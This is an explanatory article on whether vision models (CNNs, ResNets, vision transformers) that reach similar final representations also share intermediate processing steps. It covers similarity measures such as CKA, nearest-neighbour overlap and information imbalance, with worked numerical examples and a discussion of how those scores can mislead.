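# Do vision models with similar final representations process images in the same steps?

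## What it would mean for two vision models to process images alike

A vision model is a neural network that turns the pixels of an image into a list of numbers describing it. A small added component, called the head, can turn that list into a label or some other output. The model computes the description in many successive steps, called layers. Researchers have reported that models with different designs and training end with similar descriptions, and Mahner, Lam and Pereira (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined 162 models to find which visual properties they share. Models with similar final descriptions may still have computed them in different ways. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, ask whether such models also share the intermediate steps. The answer depends largely on what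 counts as sharing a step.

### Layers and representations

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) treats a network as a chain of functions. A three-layer network computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where x is the image and each layer after the first works on the previous layer's output. For a given image, each unit of a layer produces one number, its activation, and the layer's activations form a vector. The layer's representation is the set of these vectors over many images. Where the activations form a grid, as in the networks described below, researchers can flatten the grid into a vector.

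Units are numbered arbitrarily, so unit 17 in one model need not correspond to unit 17 in another. Comparisons therefore often use relations between images, such as whether two photographs that are close together in one model's representation are also close together in the other's.

The final representation is the output of the last layer before any task-specific head. Two models have shared endpoints if their final representations are similar, whatever their earlier layers do. A layer's relative depth is its position as a fraction of the model's total number of layers, which helps when comparing models with different numbers of layers. For example, layer 6 of 12 and layer 12 of 24 both have a relative depth of one half.

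### From pixels to a final representation

In a convolutional network (CNN), each convolutional layer slides small learned filters over the image, or over the previous layer's output, and records how well each filter matches the local pattern at every position. In the eight-layer network described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), the first layer applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to a colour image of 224 by 224. It sets negative responses to zero and keeps only the largest response in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55. Four more convolutional layers turn these into 256 maps of 6 by 6. In the next two layers, every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, and a classifier then outputs one probability per class.

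Each filter covers only a small part of the layer below, so units in deeper layers draw on a wider area of the image. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, rotated and resized five test images, and found that small changes greatly altered the first layer's activations but affected the top layer's less. A layer is invariant to the difference between two images if it represents them in nearly the same way. In this network, invariance to the changes tested grew with depth.

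Adding layers to a plain CNN eventually makes it worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of validation images, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one, and it also did worse on the training images. Their remedy was the residual network, or ResNet. In a ResNet a skip connection carries the input x of each block of two or three layers past those layers and adds it to what they compute:

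y = F(x) + x

The layers now only have to compute the change, F(x), called the residual update. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. The 50-layer version ends with 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 and averages each map over its positions to give a final representation of 2,048 numbers per image. ConvNeXt, a 2022 CNN used in much of the recent evidence, also has skip connections.

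A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) often uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which divide a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the paper's Base model, and the model adds a learned vector for the patch's position. The sequence also includes one extra vector, the class token, which doesn't come from any patch. The Base model then passes the sequence through twelve blocks of the same form. In each block, an attention step updates every vector using information from the others, and a small two-layer network then transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their result to their input, so a ViT has skip connections throughout, as a ResNet does. The last state of the class token is the final representation.

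CNNs and ViTs differ most in how far information can travel in one step. Each convolutional layer in a CNN combines neighbours, whereas attention can link opposite corners of the image in a ViT's first block. A viT still retains some locality. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) notes that it always processes the 256 pixels within a patch jointly, and that information from outside the patch can enter only through attention. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026), which compares two CNNs with a ViT, warns that depth in the ViT does not track the size of the visible area. The halfway point may therefore mean something different in the two kinds of model.

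### Training objectives

The architecture determines which computations a model can perform, and training selects among them by adjusting the weights to optimise a quantity called the training objective. In supervised classification, the objective measures how much probability the model gives to the correct label of each image. The ViT and ConvNeXt that Mahaut and Baroni compare are both supervised classifiers.

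Other objectives need no labels. Contrastive learning takes two altered views of one photograph, such as two crops, and trains the network to move their vectors closer together and the vectors of different photographs further apart. Self-distillation trains one copy of the network to match another copy's output for a different view of the same photograph. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to models that combine vision and language, notes that this encourages invariance to the alterations without negative examples, which in contrastive learning are the different photographs.

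Models can also be trained to predict parts of an image. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides a large share of an image's patches and learns to reconstruct them from the rest. Image GPT (iGPT) trains a transformer to predict the next pixel in an image with reduced resolution and colours. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) describes the training of DINOv2, a widely used model, as self-distillation with objectives for whole images and for masked patches, on 142 million curated images.

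*Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) describes the standard method for image-text matching, which uses one network for images and one for text. Training on 400 million image-text pairs from the web made the vectors of an image and a text similar if they matched and dissimilar if they didn't.

Researchers can vary architecture and objective separately. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), for example, trains one architecture with four objectives, using matched compute. Many comparisons of ready-made models lack this control, so a difference between DINOv2 and ConvNeXt, for instance, could come from the architecture, objective, data or model size.

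### One endpoint, two routes

Mahaut and Baroni illustrate the question with two models that sort pictures, each showing a red circle, red square, blue circle or blue square. One model separates the colours in its first layer and then splits each colour group by shape. The other separates the shapes first and then splits by colour. Both end with the same four groups, so comparing their final representations would show no difference. Halfway through, however, red circles are grouped with red squares in the first model and with blue circles in the second.

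In this example, the colour-first model cannot discard shape in its first layer, because later layers would have no way to recover it. The middle layers of both models must therefore carry both colour and shape in some form, but they differ in which property has more influence on how the images are arranged. Comparing which images are neighbours in each layer would reveal this difference, but testing what information each layer contains might not.

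Two networks can produce the same output from very different hidden representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives the full set of weights that solve a given task equally well in networks of two linear layers, and shows that this set allows almost arbitrary hidden representations. For example, rotating or stretching the hidden layer's representation leaves the output unchanged if the weights that follow undo the change. In one illustration, the hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant. Braun, Grant and Saxe also took a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

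Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a hidden layer like the elephant example. Braun and colleagues also found that if a linear network's solution must be as robust as possible to random noise in the weights, the training data alone determine how similar any two images are in the hidden layer. Requiring robustness to noise in the images, or good performance on new data, does not have this effect. These networks are small, and the result holds their output fixed, while the question here is about the final representation. But transforming a layer and undoing the transformation in the next works for any later layer one wishes to hold fixed. Models with the same final representation therefore need not share the intermediate ones, and finding out whether large trained models do requires measurement.

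### Five meanings of "same processing"

The phrase can stand for at least five different claims, and evidence for one may say little about the others.

Researchers most directly test the claim that layers at matching relative depth have similar representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reviews work that supports this claim, and adds that comparisons of CNNs with ViTs complicate the claim. A finding that the middle layer of one model most resembled an early or late layer of the other would count against it. So would a finding that a layer resembled all of the other model's layers equally, since depth would then not predict similarity. Similar final representations guarantee a match only at the end. One model might reach its final representation a third of the way through and hardly change it afterwards, while another reaches it only in its last two layers.

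A looser claim is that two models go through the same stages in the same order, even if they reach each stage at quite different depths. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and combinations of edge and colour in the second layer of their CNN, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and entire objects in the fifth. *LSA-PAST* (2026) summarises later work on ViTs as finding a similar order, with colour, texture and simple edges first, then object structure, then relations across the whole image. The claim fails if a model groups images by object before it groups them by texture, or if it skips or undoes a stage. Final representations alone cannot show whether the order was the same. In the colour-and-shape example, the four final groups do not reveal which property came first.

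One can also compare how each layer changes the representation. In *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) describe a network as a path from pixels to labels, in which each layer is a step with a size and a direction. Two paths between the same points can differ in both, and the researchers found both differences between wide and deep residual networks. It would be evidence against similar changes if one model jumped abruptly where the other moved gradually, or if their steps were equal in size but different in direction. Similar representations at every depth would not establish that the layers make similar changes. He and colleagues found that residual updates are generally small, so most of a block's output is its input carried forward. Two models could therefore look alike at each layer because of what they carry forward, even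 if they add different things.

A more practical test is whether parts of the two models are interchangeable. If two models do the same work in the same order, the later layers of one should be able to continue from the earlier layers of the other. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) uses this approach, joining two frozen models through a small trained layer. If the joined model performs badly even though each original performs well and the connecting layer was adequately trained, that is evidence against the claim that the models process images in the same steps. This can happen even when their final representations are similar, because each model's later layers have adapted to its own middle representation. Good performance is harder to interpret, because the connecting layer may itself convert one model's representation into the other's.

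The strongest claim is that both models compute the same features with the same circuits. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, often a single unit, that responds to something such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The paper traces how the CNN InceptionV1 recognises dog heads facing either way. The network keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads over three layers, each inhibiting the other, and then merges them. It could have used a much cruder method and detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any position. Two models that used these different methods could both end with a unit for dog heads, and only inspecting the weights would tell them apart.

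Correlated activations are not enough to show that two models process images in the same steps. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which would often respond to the same photographs. They ask for matching features in several layers of several models, with the same pattern of weights between those features, and they call their own evidence for this anecdotal. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had already distinguished networks whose individual features match one to one from networks in which only groups of features span similar spaces. The second kind can have similar representations without any matching units. If two models built the same feature from different earlier features, that would be direct evidence against shared circuits.

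Such cases are known outside vision. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that two language models with different random starting weights developed qualitatively different circuits for the same arithmetic task. *What, Where, and How* (2026) finds that two language models for program code have circuits for the same concepts but build them up differently and at different depths. The five claims therefore cannot be ranked so that the strongest implies all the others, since models may compute the same things in different places.

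### Why the answer matters

Tracing circuits is slow, and Olah and colleagues speak of thousands of hours spent on individual neurons. How useful that work is beyond the model under study depends on how much other models share with it. If features and circuits recur widely, they suggest, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features. If they mostly do not, it would make more sense to concentrate on a few socially important models. Models might also share only the order of their stages. An investigator would then know where in a new model to look for textures or object parts, but would still have to work out from its weights how it computes them.

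The other practical question is whether models fail on the same images. Suppose poor light makes red and blue hard to tell apart. The colour-first model makes errors at its first step and carries them into later layers, while the shape-first model has already sorted the shapes before it uses colour. Two models with different intermediate steps might therefore make different mistakes on unusual images even if their final representations agree on ordinary ones, which would make the second model a more useful check on the first. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that common processing patterns could reveal "shared vulnerabilities", but they did not test whether models with more similar steps fail on the same images.

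## Measuring similarity between layers and between layer-to-layer changes

To test whether two models process images in the same steps, researchers need one measure of how similar two layers are and another of how similarly the models change the representation from one layer to the next. Most scores compare how two layers arrange the same set of images, because individual units do not correspond across models.

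### Centred kernel alignment

The most widely used score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced to the comparison of neural networks. To compute the linear version for one layer from each model, one shows both models the same n images and writes the two layers' activations as matrices X and Y, with a row for each image and a column for each unit.

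Multiplying X by its own transpose turns activations into relations between images:

K = XXᵀ

The entry in row i and column j of the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ is the dot product of the layer's vectors for images i and j, which is large and positive if the two images activate the layer in the same way. For n images, K is n × n however many units the layer has, so one can compare it directly with the second layer's Gram matrix, L = YYᵀ.

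Dot products depend on where zero lies. If every unit had a large constant activation, all pairs of images would look alike. Subtracting each unit's mean over the n images removes this effect. Applied to the Gram matrix, the same operation is K̄ = HKH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The last step multiplies each entry of K̄ by the matching entry of L̄, adds up the products, and divides by the sizes of the two matrices:

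CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ ‖L̄‖)

Here ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K̄‖ is the square root of the sum of K̄'s squared entries. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as lists of numbers. It is 1 if both layers have the same pattern of similarities between images, up to an overall scale. It is 0 if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other.

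CKA does not change if one shifts all of a layer's vectors by the same amount, multiplies them all by the same positive number, or rotates or reflects them together, which includes renumbering the units. It does change if one stretches some directions more than others, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same value for all layers with as many independent directions as there are images, so it cannot distinguish between them. They also observed that the directions in which images vary most tend to be similar across retrained networks, so the scale of a direction carries information.

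This choice is a drawback for studying shared processing, because CKA registers a difference even when the next layer's weights undo the stretch and the output stays the same, as in the networks of Braun and colleagues.

### The colour-and-shape example in numbers

The two models that sort red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares give a small test case. With the images in that order, colour is c = (1, 1, −1, −1) and shape is s = (1, −1, 1, −1). Suppose the middle layer has one unit in each model, which holds c in model A and s in model B, and the final layer of both models has two units, one for each property. Every column already has a mean of zero, so centring changes nothing.

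For layers with one unit, the inner product of the two Gram matrices is the squared dot product of the two columns. For the two middle layers, c · s = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so CKA is 0. The final representations are identical, so their CKA is 1.

The final Gram matrix is ccᵀ + ssᵀ. Its inner product with A's middle Gram matrix, ccᵀ, is 4² + 0² = 16. The size of ccᵀ is 4, and the size of ccᵀ + ssᵀ is √(16 + 16), or about 5.66. CKA between A's middle layer and its final layer is therefore 16 / (4 × 5.66), or about 0.71. The same calculation gives 0.71 for B.

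A real colour-first model would have to keep shape in some form, so suppose instead that A's middle layer has a second unit holding 0.1s, and B's has a second unit holding 0.1c. A linear probe could then recover both colour and shape from either layer, but CKA between the two layers rises only from 0 to 0.02, because it depends on which property dominates the arrangement of the images. A low CKA value is evidence that the layers arrange images differently, but it does not show that either layer lacks information.

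### Scores based on nearest neighbours

CKA depends on all pairs of images, including very dissimilar ones, while other scores depend only on which images lie closest together. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, for example, is the fraction of an image's k nearest neighbours in representation A that are also among its k nearest in representation B, averaged over all images. With k = 10, an image with three shared neighbours has an overlap of 0.3. Unrelated representations of N images would score about k/N by chance, which is 0.001 for k = 10 and N = 10,000.

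The two approaches can also be combined. *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on forgetting during further training, gives the formula for a version of CKA that keeps only the Gram matrix entries for pairs of images that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both representations. If every pair qualifies, the score reduces to ordinary CKA.

Overlap treats all misses alike. A neighbour that falls from 10th to 11th place counts the same as one that falls to 9,000th. Information imbalance, which Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, uses the rank itself. For each image, one finds its nearest neighbour in A and looks up that neighbour's rank in B, where rank 1 is the nearest. Then

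Δ(A→B) = (2/N) × the mean of these ranks

If each image's nearest neighbour in A is also its nearest neighbour in B, every rank is 1 and the score is 2/N, which is close to 0. If the two representations are unrelated, the mean rank is about N/2 and the score is about 1. With 10,000 images, a mean rank of 1,000 gives a score of 0.2, which means that an image's nearest neighbour in A is, on average, among the closest tenth of images in B.

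Swapping A and B usually changes the result. Glielmo and colleagues illustrate this with points scattered in a plane. Points that are close in the plane are also close along the x-axis, but points that are close along the x-axis may be far apart in the plane. The imbalance is therefore low from plane to axis and higher from axis to plane, which shows that the plane contains all the information in the axis and more. Two low scores mean that the representations are nearly equivalent, and two scores near 1 mean that they are independent. Two similar scores in between mean that each representation has information the other lacks. CKA is symmetric, so it gives only one number for each pair of layers and cannot show which layer has kept more information.

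*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes that rotating a representation or rescaling it uniformly does not change information imbalance or CKA. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text and images* (2025) tests information imbalance on synthetic data in which one representation has collapsed into a few noisy dimensions, and finds that the score differs between the two directions, as expected.

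The colour-and-shape example shows how the two scores relate. Suppose there are many pictures of each of the four kinds, in equal numbers. Pictures of one kind lie almost on top of each other in every layer, and tiny random differences, unrelated between layers, settle which is nearest. The middle layers again hold only colour in A and only shape in B. The scores are then approximately:

| Representations compared | CKA | Δ, first to second | Δ, second to first |
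|---|---|---|---|
| A's middle and B's middle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A's middle and A's final | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| A's final and B's final | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The final representation predicts neighbours in the middle layer better than the reverse, because it separates the images by shape as well as colour. In the last row, CKA does not distinguish between the two final representations, but information imbalance stays above 0 because the order within each of the four groups differs.

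The two scores can disagree more sharply if each middle layer also carries the other property at a tenth of the strength and the random differences are smaller still. Every picture's nearest neighbour then matches it in both colour and shape. Information imbalance between the middle layers falls to 0.25, the same as between the final layers, so by nearest neighbours the two models look equally similar at both stages. CKA between the middle layers is still only 0.02, which would mean that the models process images in very different steps. A study that reports only one kind of score can therefore miss either the similarity or the difference.

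### Comparing the changes

A simple way to study how a network changes its representation is to compare its layers with each other. Kornblith and colleagues did this for plain CNNs of increasing depth on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the network eight times as deep as the basic one, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. The accuracy of linear probes stopped improving less than halfway through this network, which confirmed that these layers added little. Comparing two models at half their depth would therefore mean little if one of them were such a network.

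In models with skip connections, one can compare either the accumulated representations, F(x) + x, or just the residual updates, F(x). The two comparisons can give very different scores. Suppose two models both carry colour, c, into a block. In a second unit, model A's block adds 0.2s and model B's adds 0.2t, where t = (1, −1, −1, 1) groups red circles with blue squares. CKA is 0.998 between the accumulated representations but 0 between the updates.

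Kornblith and colleagues saw a related effect in a 62-layer ResNet. The representations after each addition resembled each other but not the activations inside the blocks. The architecture therefore produced a grid pattern in a plot of CKA between all pairs of layers.

The researchers also compared updates directly, in ten copies of a transformer trained to translate English into German. Each copy had twelve sublayers, alternating between attention and small feed-forward networks. They checked how often a sublayer in one copy was most similar to the sublayer in the same position in another copy. With linear CKA, this happened 86.0% of the time for the updates and 73.6% for the accumulated representations. The similarities between updates also formed a checkerboard pattern, because attention updates resembled other attention updates more than feed-forward ones. But when CKA used a kernel based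 on distance instead of the dot product, the accumulated representations matched more often than the updates, 98.1% of the time compared with 89.1%. The choice of similarity score can therefore affect whether updates or accumulated representations agree more closely across models.

### A network as a path

Comparing updates one block at a time leaves out how the steps fit together. If one divides each centred Gram matrix by its size, it becomes a list of numbers with length 1, which is a point on a sphere in many dimensions. Each layer is then a point on that sphere, and the network is a path from the pixels to the final representation. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two points, so its arccosine, angular CKA, is the distance between them along the surface:

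d(X, Y) = arccos(CKA)

Unlike CKA, angular CKA is a true distance, so going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. The shortest route between two points is called a geodesic, and on a sphere it is an arc of a great circle. A layer's step length is the angular CKA between its input and its output. A layer that only rotates or rescales its input has a step length of zero. One can also measure the angle between two steps that meet at a point.

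In the four-image example, CKA values of 0, 1 and 0.71 become angles of 90, 0 and 45 degrees. The two middle layers are 90 degrees apart and each is 45 degrees from the shared final layer, so the final layer lies halfway along the shortest arc between them. The last steps of the two models are therefore equally long but arrive from opposite directions. Comparing only step lengths would show no difference between the models, even though the directions of their last steps differ as much as possible.

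Directions are easy to compare here because both steps end at the same point. Steps that start and end at different points on the sphere have no common frame, so each must be measured against a shared reference point. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, the published version of their 2022 paper, use the correct labels as that point. They treat the labels as another representation, in which all images of a class have the same vector. They then split each step into progress along the geodesic towards the labels and deviation at right angles to it.

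They trained two kinds of networks on CIFAR-10: ResNets of various depths and widths, and CNNs from the VGG family, which have no skip connections. Each design was trained from five random initializations. They then computed the paths from 1,000 test images. Training generally lengthened the steps. Deeper networks took shorter steps on average, with less progress and less deviation in each. But even very deep networks had a few long steps, about as long as those in shallow ones, so a deep network does not simply divide a shallow network's path into equal smaller pieces. Wider ResNets deviated less and took more direct routes to the labels.

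Training did not straighten the paths, although the researchers had expected it to. After training, successive steps met at angles only slightly above 90 degrees, where 180 would be a straight line, and in shallow, wide networks the turns became sharper than before training. Random directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, which could explain angles near 90 degrees but not why the untrained paths were straighter. All the networks' paths were also far from the geodesic between pixels and labels. Lange and colleagues suggest that the distance measure may be the wrong one, that the networks may be inefficient, or that a single layer may be unable to move the representation straight towards the labels. They consider the last explanation at least partly true, because a layer has far fewer adjustable weights than there are directions on the sphere.

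On a single map of all the networks, the paths of ResNets and VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 nearly coincided. The paths of networks trained on TinyImageNet started out similarly but then diverged, even though both groups processed the same CIFAR-10 images. This is evidence that the training task influences the path, and that CNNs of different designs follow roughly the same path when trained on the same task. But the map shows only the two dimensions with the largest variation, so networks that coincide there may differ in others. The study also includes no ViTs or models trained without labels.

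As Lange and colleagues acknowledge, a distance is also limited for this purpose because it is the same in both directions, whereas a transformation may be much simpler to carry out than to reverse.

*How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (He, Williams and Harvey, 2026) later applied the same geometry to differences between trained models. It studies data augmentation, the practice of altering training images, for example by rotating them or adding noise. Each path follows one layer across models trained with increasingly strong alterations, with one point per model. Instead of angular CKA, the paper uses a shape distance, which is the angle that remains after rotating one layer's cloud of image vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible.

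For one ResNet design trained on CIFAR-10, stronger augmentation moved the representation of unaltered test images steadily away from its position without augmentation. The path was regular enough to predict how much noise had been used in a model's training from its representation alone. Across eight types of augmentation, each tested at four strengths, the angles between paths were roughly 60 to 81 degrees. Random directions would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart, so the effects of different augmentations appear to overlap partly. Averaging the predictions of models from two paths improved accuracy more when the angle between the paths was larger. This would be expected if models whose representations had moved in different directions also made different mistakes. However, the study varied only the augmentation and followed a single layer at a time.

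### When the scores mislead

CKA is sensitive to outliers. Klabunde and colleagues describe a case in which moving a single image in one of two identical representations lowers their CKA almost to zero, even though the classes remain just as easy to separate. For example, if both representations place 1,000 images in two equal groups at +1 and −1, and one image then moves very far away in the second representation, that image dominates the second Gram matrix and CKA falls from 1 towards 1/999. Information imbalance would hardly change, because only the ranks involving that image are affected.

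The opposite error is also possible, because a few strong directions can produce a high score. CKA compares the directions in which the images vary in each representation, and weights each match between two directions by the product of their variances. Kornblith and colleagues found that the final 64-unit representations of two retrained networks shared a subspace of about ten dimensions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. A high CKA between final representations may therefore reflect little more than agreement on the classes. In a related architecture, though, CKA computed separately within each class was close to CKA over all the images, so the grouping by class cannot fully explain the similarity.

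The CKA estimate also depends on the number of images. For two unrelated layers of p units filled with independent random numbers, the standard estimate on n images is about p/(p + n), because every image is similar to itself in both Gram matrices. With 9,000 units and 1,000 images, that is 0.9. Activations in trained layers are far from independent, so the bias is usually smaller, but Lange and colleagues found that removing it from the standard estimate would take an impractical number of images. Their estimate leaves out the diagonal of the Gram matrices, which compares each image with itself, and its bias shrinks much faster as images are added.

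The choice of images also matters. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, had similar early layers but different later ones. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) finds that whether models similar on one set of images are also similar on another depends mainly on the training objective, and less on architecture or size. A result for photographs of everyday objects may therefore not hold for other kinds of image, and may hold more consistently for some groups of models than for others.

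Even a reliable measure of representational similarity does not measure functional similarity. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that one can often change CKA considerably without changing a model's behaviour much. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same problem in training. Its language models learned to have low CKA with one another, as the objective required, but their predictions stayed very similar. Image classifiers responded differently because the same objective also changed the gradients of their task loss, whereas the language models' gradients had stayed similar to one another.

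*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) checks several similarity scores against differences in behaviour. A score that rotates one representation to fit the other, as in the augmentation study, did well on most tests. Klabunde and colleagues review this and similar work and conclude that no score was consistently best. A finding about shared processing deserves more confidence if it appears under both CKA and a nearest-neighbour score than if it appears under only one.

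### Reference values

A CKA of 0.6 between the middle layers of a CNN and a ViT cannot be interpreted on its own. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes this criticism of CKA in general and contrasts it with stitching, which measures the performance of a working model. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) notes that versions of CKA with different kernels, estimators or scaling give different values on the same data, so scores from separate studies may not be comparable. To interpret a score, we need to compare it with the scores that the same procedure gives for models whose relation is already known.

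Retrained copies of one model serve as the upper reference for similarity, because they share the same architecture, data and objective and differ only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer CNN and used several similarity scores to find the most similar layer in another copy for each layer. This was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and 15.1% with the best of the older scores based on canonical correlation, which looks for directions in the two layers that correlate as strongly as possible. A score that cannot match the layers of near-identical models is of little use for matching the layers of a CNN to those of a ViT.

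The distance between copies of a model trained from different random seeds can also serve as a unit for measuring other differences. He, Williams and Harvey compared the effects of adding noise to patches of the training images and changing the random seed, in both a ResNet and a small ViT. At low noise levels the two effects were about equally large. The added noise clearly moved the final representation further than a new seed did only at noise settings above about 0.2. By the same reasoning, a difference between two architectures counts as a difference in processing only if it exceeds the difference between two copies of each.

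Untrained networks provide the lower baseline for similarity scores. Images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations even under random filters, so two networks can score above zero before training. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, trained networks resembled each other much more than they resembled untrained ones, which shows that training produced most of the similarity. Wider networks also had more similar representations, and CKA approached 1 as width grew, so comparisons between models of different sizes need a correction for width and depth.

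With both references, we can interpret the CKA of 0.6. If retrained copies of each model score 0.65 with one another at the same depth, the CNN and the ViT are almost as similar to each other as retrained copies of either one are. If the copies score 0.95, a large difference between the CNN and the ViT remains to be explained. If an untrained CNN and an untrained ViT already score 0.55, most of the 0.6 comes from the images and the architectures rather than from what the two models learned to do.

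## How closely different models' final representations agree

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that different models increasingly reach the same final representation. It proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and captions are the shadows, and the events behind them are the objects.

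### The evidence from 78 vision models

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. Seventeen were ViTs of various sizes and training objectives, 60 were ResNets trained by contrastive learning, and one was an untrained ResNet. They measured each model's competence by training linear probes on its representation for 19 classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by competence and computed the average mutual nearest-neighbour overlap within each group, using the ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 scene photographs from Places-365. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01.

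The final representations of models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another about which photographs were neighbours. The cause is hard to identify because 49 of the 78 models share the same small architecture, ResNet-18, and the same contrastive objective, and differ only in their training images, some of which were synthetic. The weak models' representations may differ because the models were trained on very different images, rather than because weak models' representations differ in general.

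In describing this comparison, Huh and colleagues do not say which layer the representations came from. In a second comparison, between vision models and language models that read the images' captions, they scored every pair of layers and kept the highest score. This search can match a middle layer of one model with the last layer of the other, so it does not measure how closely the final representations agree. The highest overlap between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, and they left open whether that is weak agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

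They chose to compare nearest neighbours after CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. CKA also depends on how far apart unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and they doubted that models need to agree on those distances.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues offer three explanations for why models' final representations might agree, which could all be true. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. If a best representation exists, larger models can come closer to it. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which would keep large models from using their extra capacity to develop complicated representations of their own.

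For one family of contrastive learners, they also derive what the final representation should be. Suppose the world is a sequence of separate events, and each image records one event without losing any information. The learner sees pairs of images and must tell those that occurred close together in time from those drawn at random. In the best solution, the dot product of the vectors for images a and b equals, up to a constant,

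log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that events a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. The formula depends only on how often events occur together. A second learner that received lossless text descriptions of the same events would therefore end up with the same dot products.

Real photographs and captions each leave out information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, so the derivation describes an ideal case. It also identifies only the best final representation, not the layers that lead to it.

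### Correcting for width and for the search over layers

Larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons and proposes one correction for both.

CKA between unrelated layers rises with the ratio of units to images, so wide models, which have many units per layer, can look alike by chance. Width can also exaggerate real similarity. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of layers that share a signal and prove that, with a fixed number of images, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers widen, even though the true value stays below 1. Neighbour overlap avoids this effect because its chance score does not depend on width.

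Gröger and colleagues compared the last layers of vision transformers of different widths within two model families, using the same 1,024 images. The CKA score that chance alone could produce rose with the combined width of the two layers, with a correlation of 0.88.

The other effect comes from searching for the best-matching pair of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,024 about 3.2. Layers of one model resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller, but deeper models still have more chances to score high by luck.

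To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues measure what chance produces in the same models:

1. Compute the score for the two models, including any search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the images of one model, so that its vector for a dog might now stand beside the other model's vector for a bridge. Use the same shuffle in all its layers.
3. Repeat the whole computation, including the search, and record the result.
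4. After a few hundred shuffles, set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
5. Rescale the original score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1.

For scores with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

s_cal = max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

A CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5.

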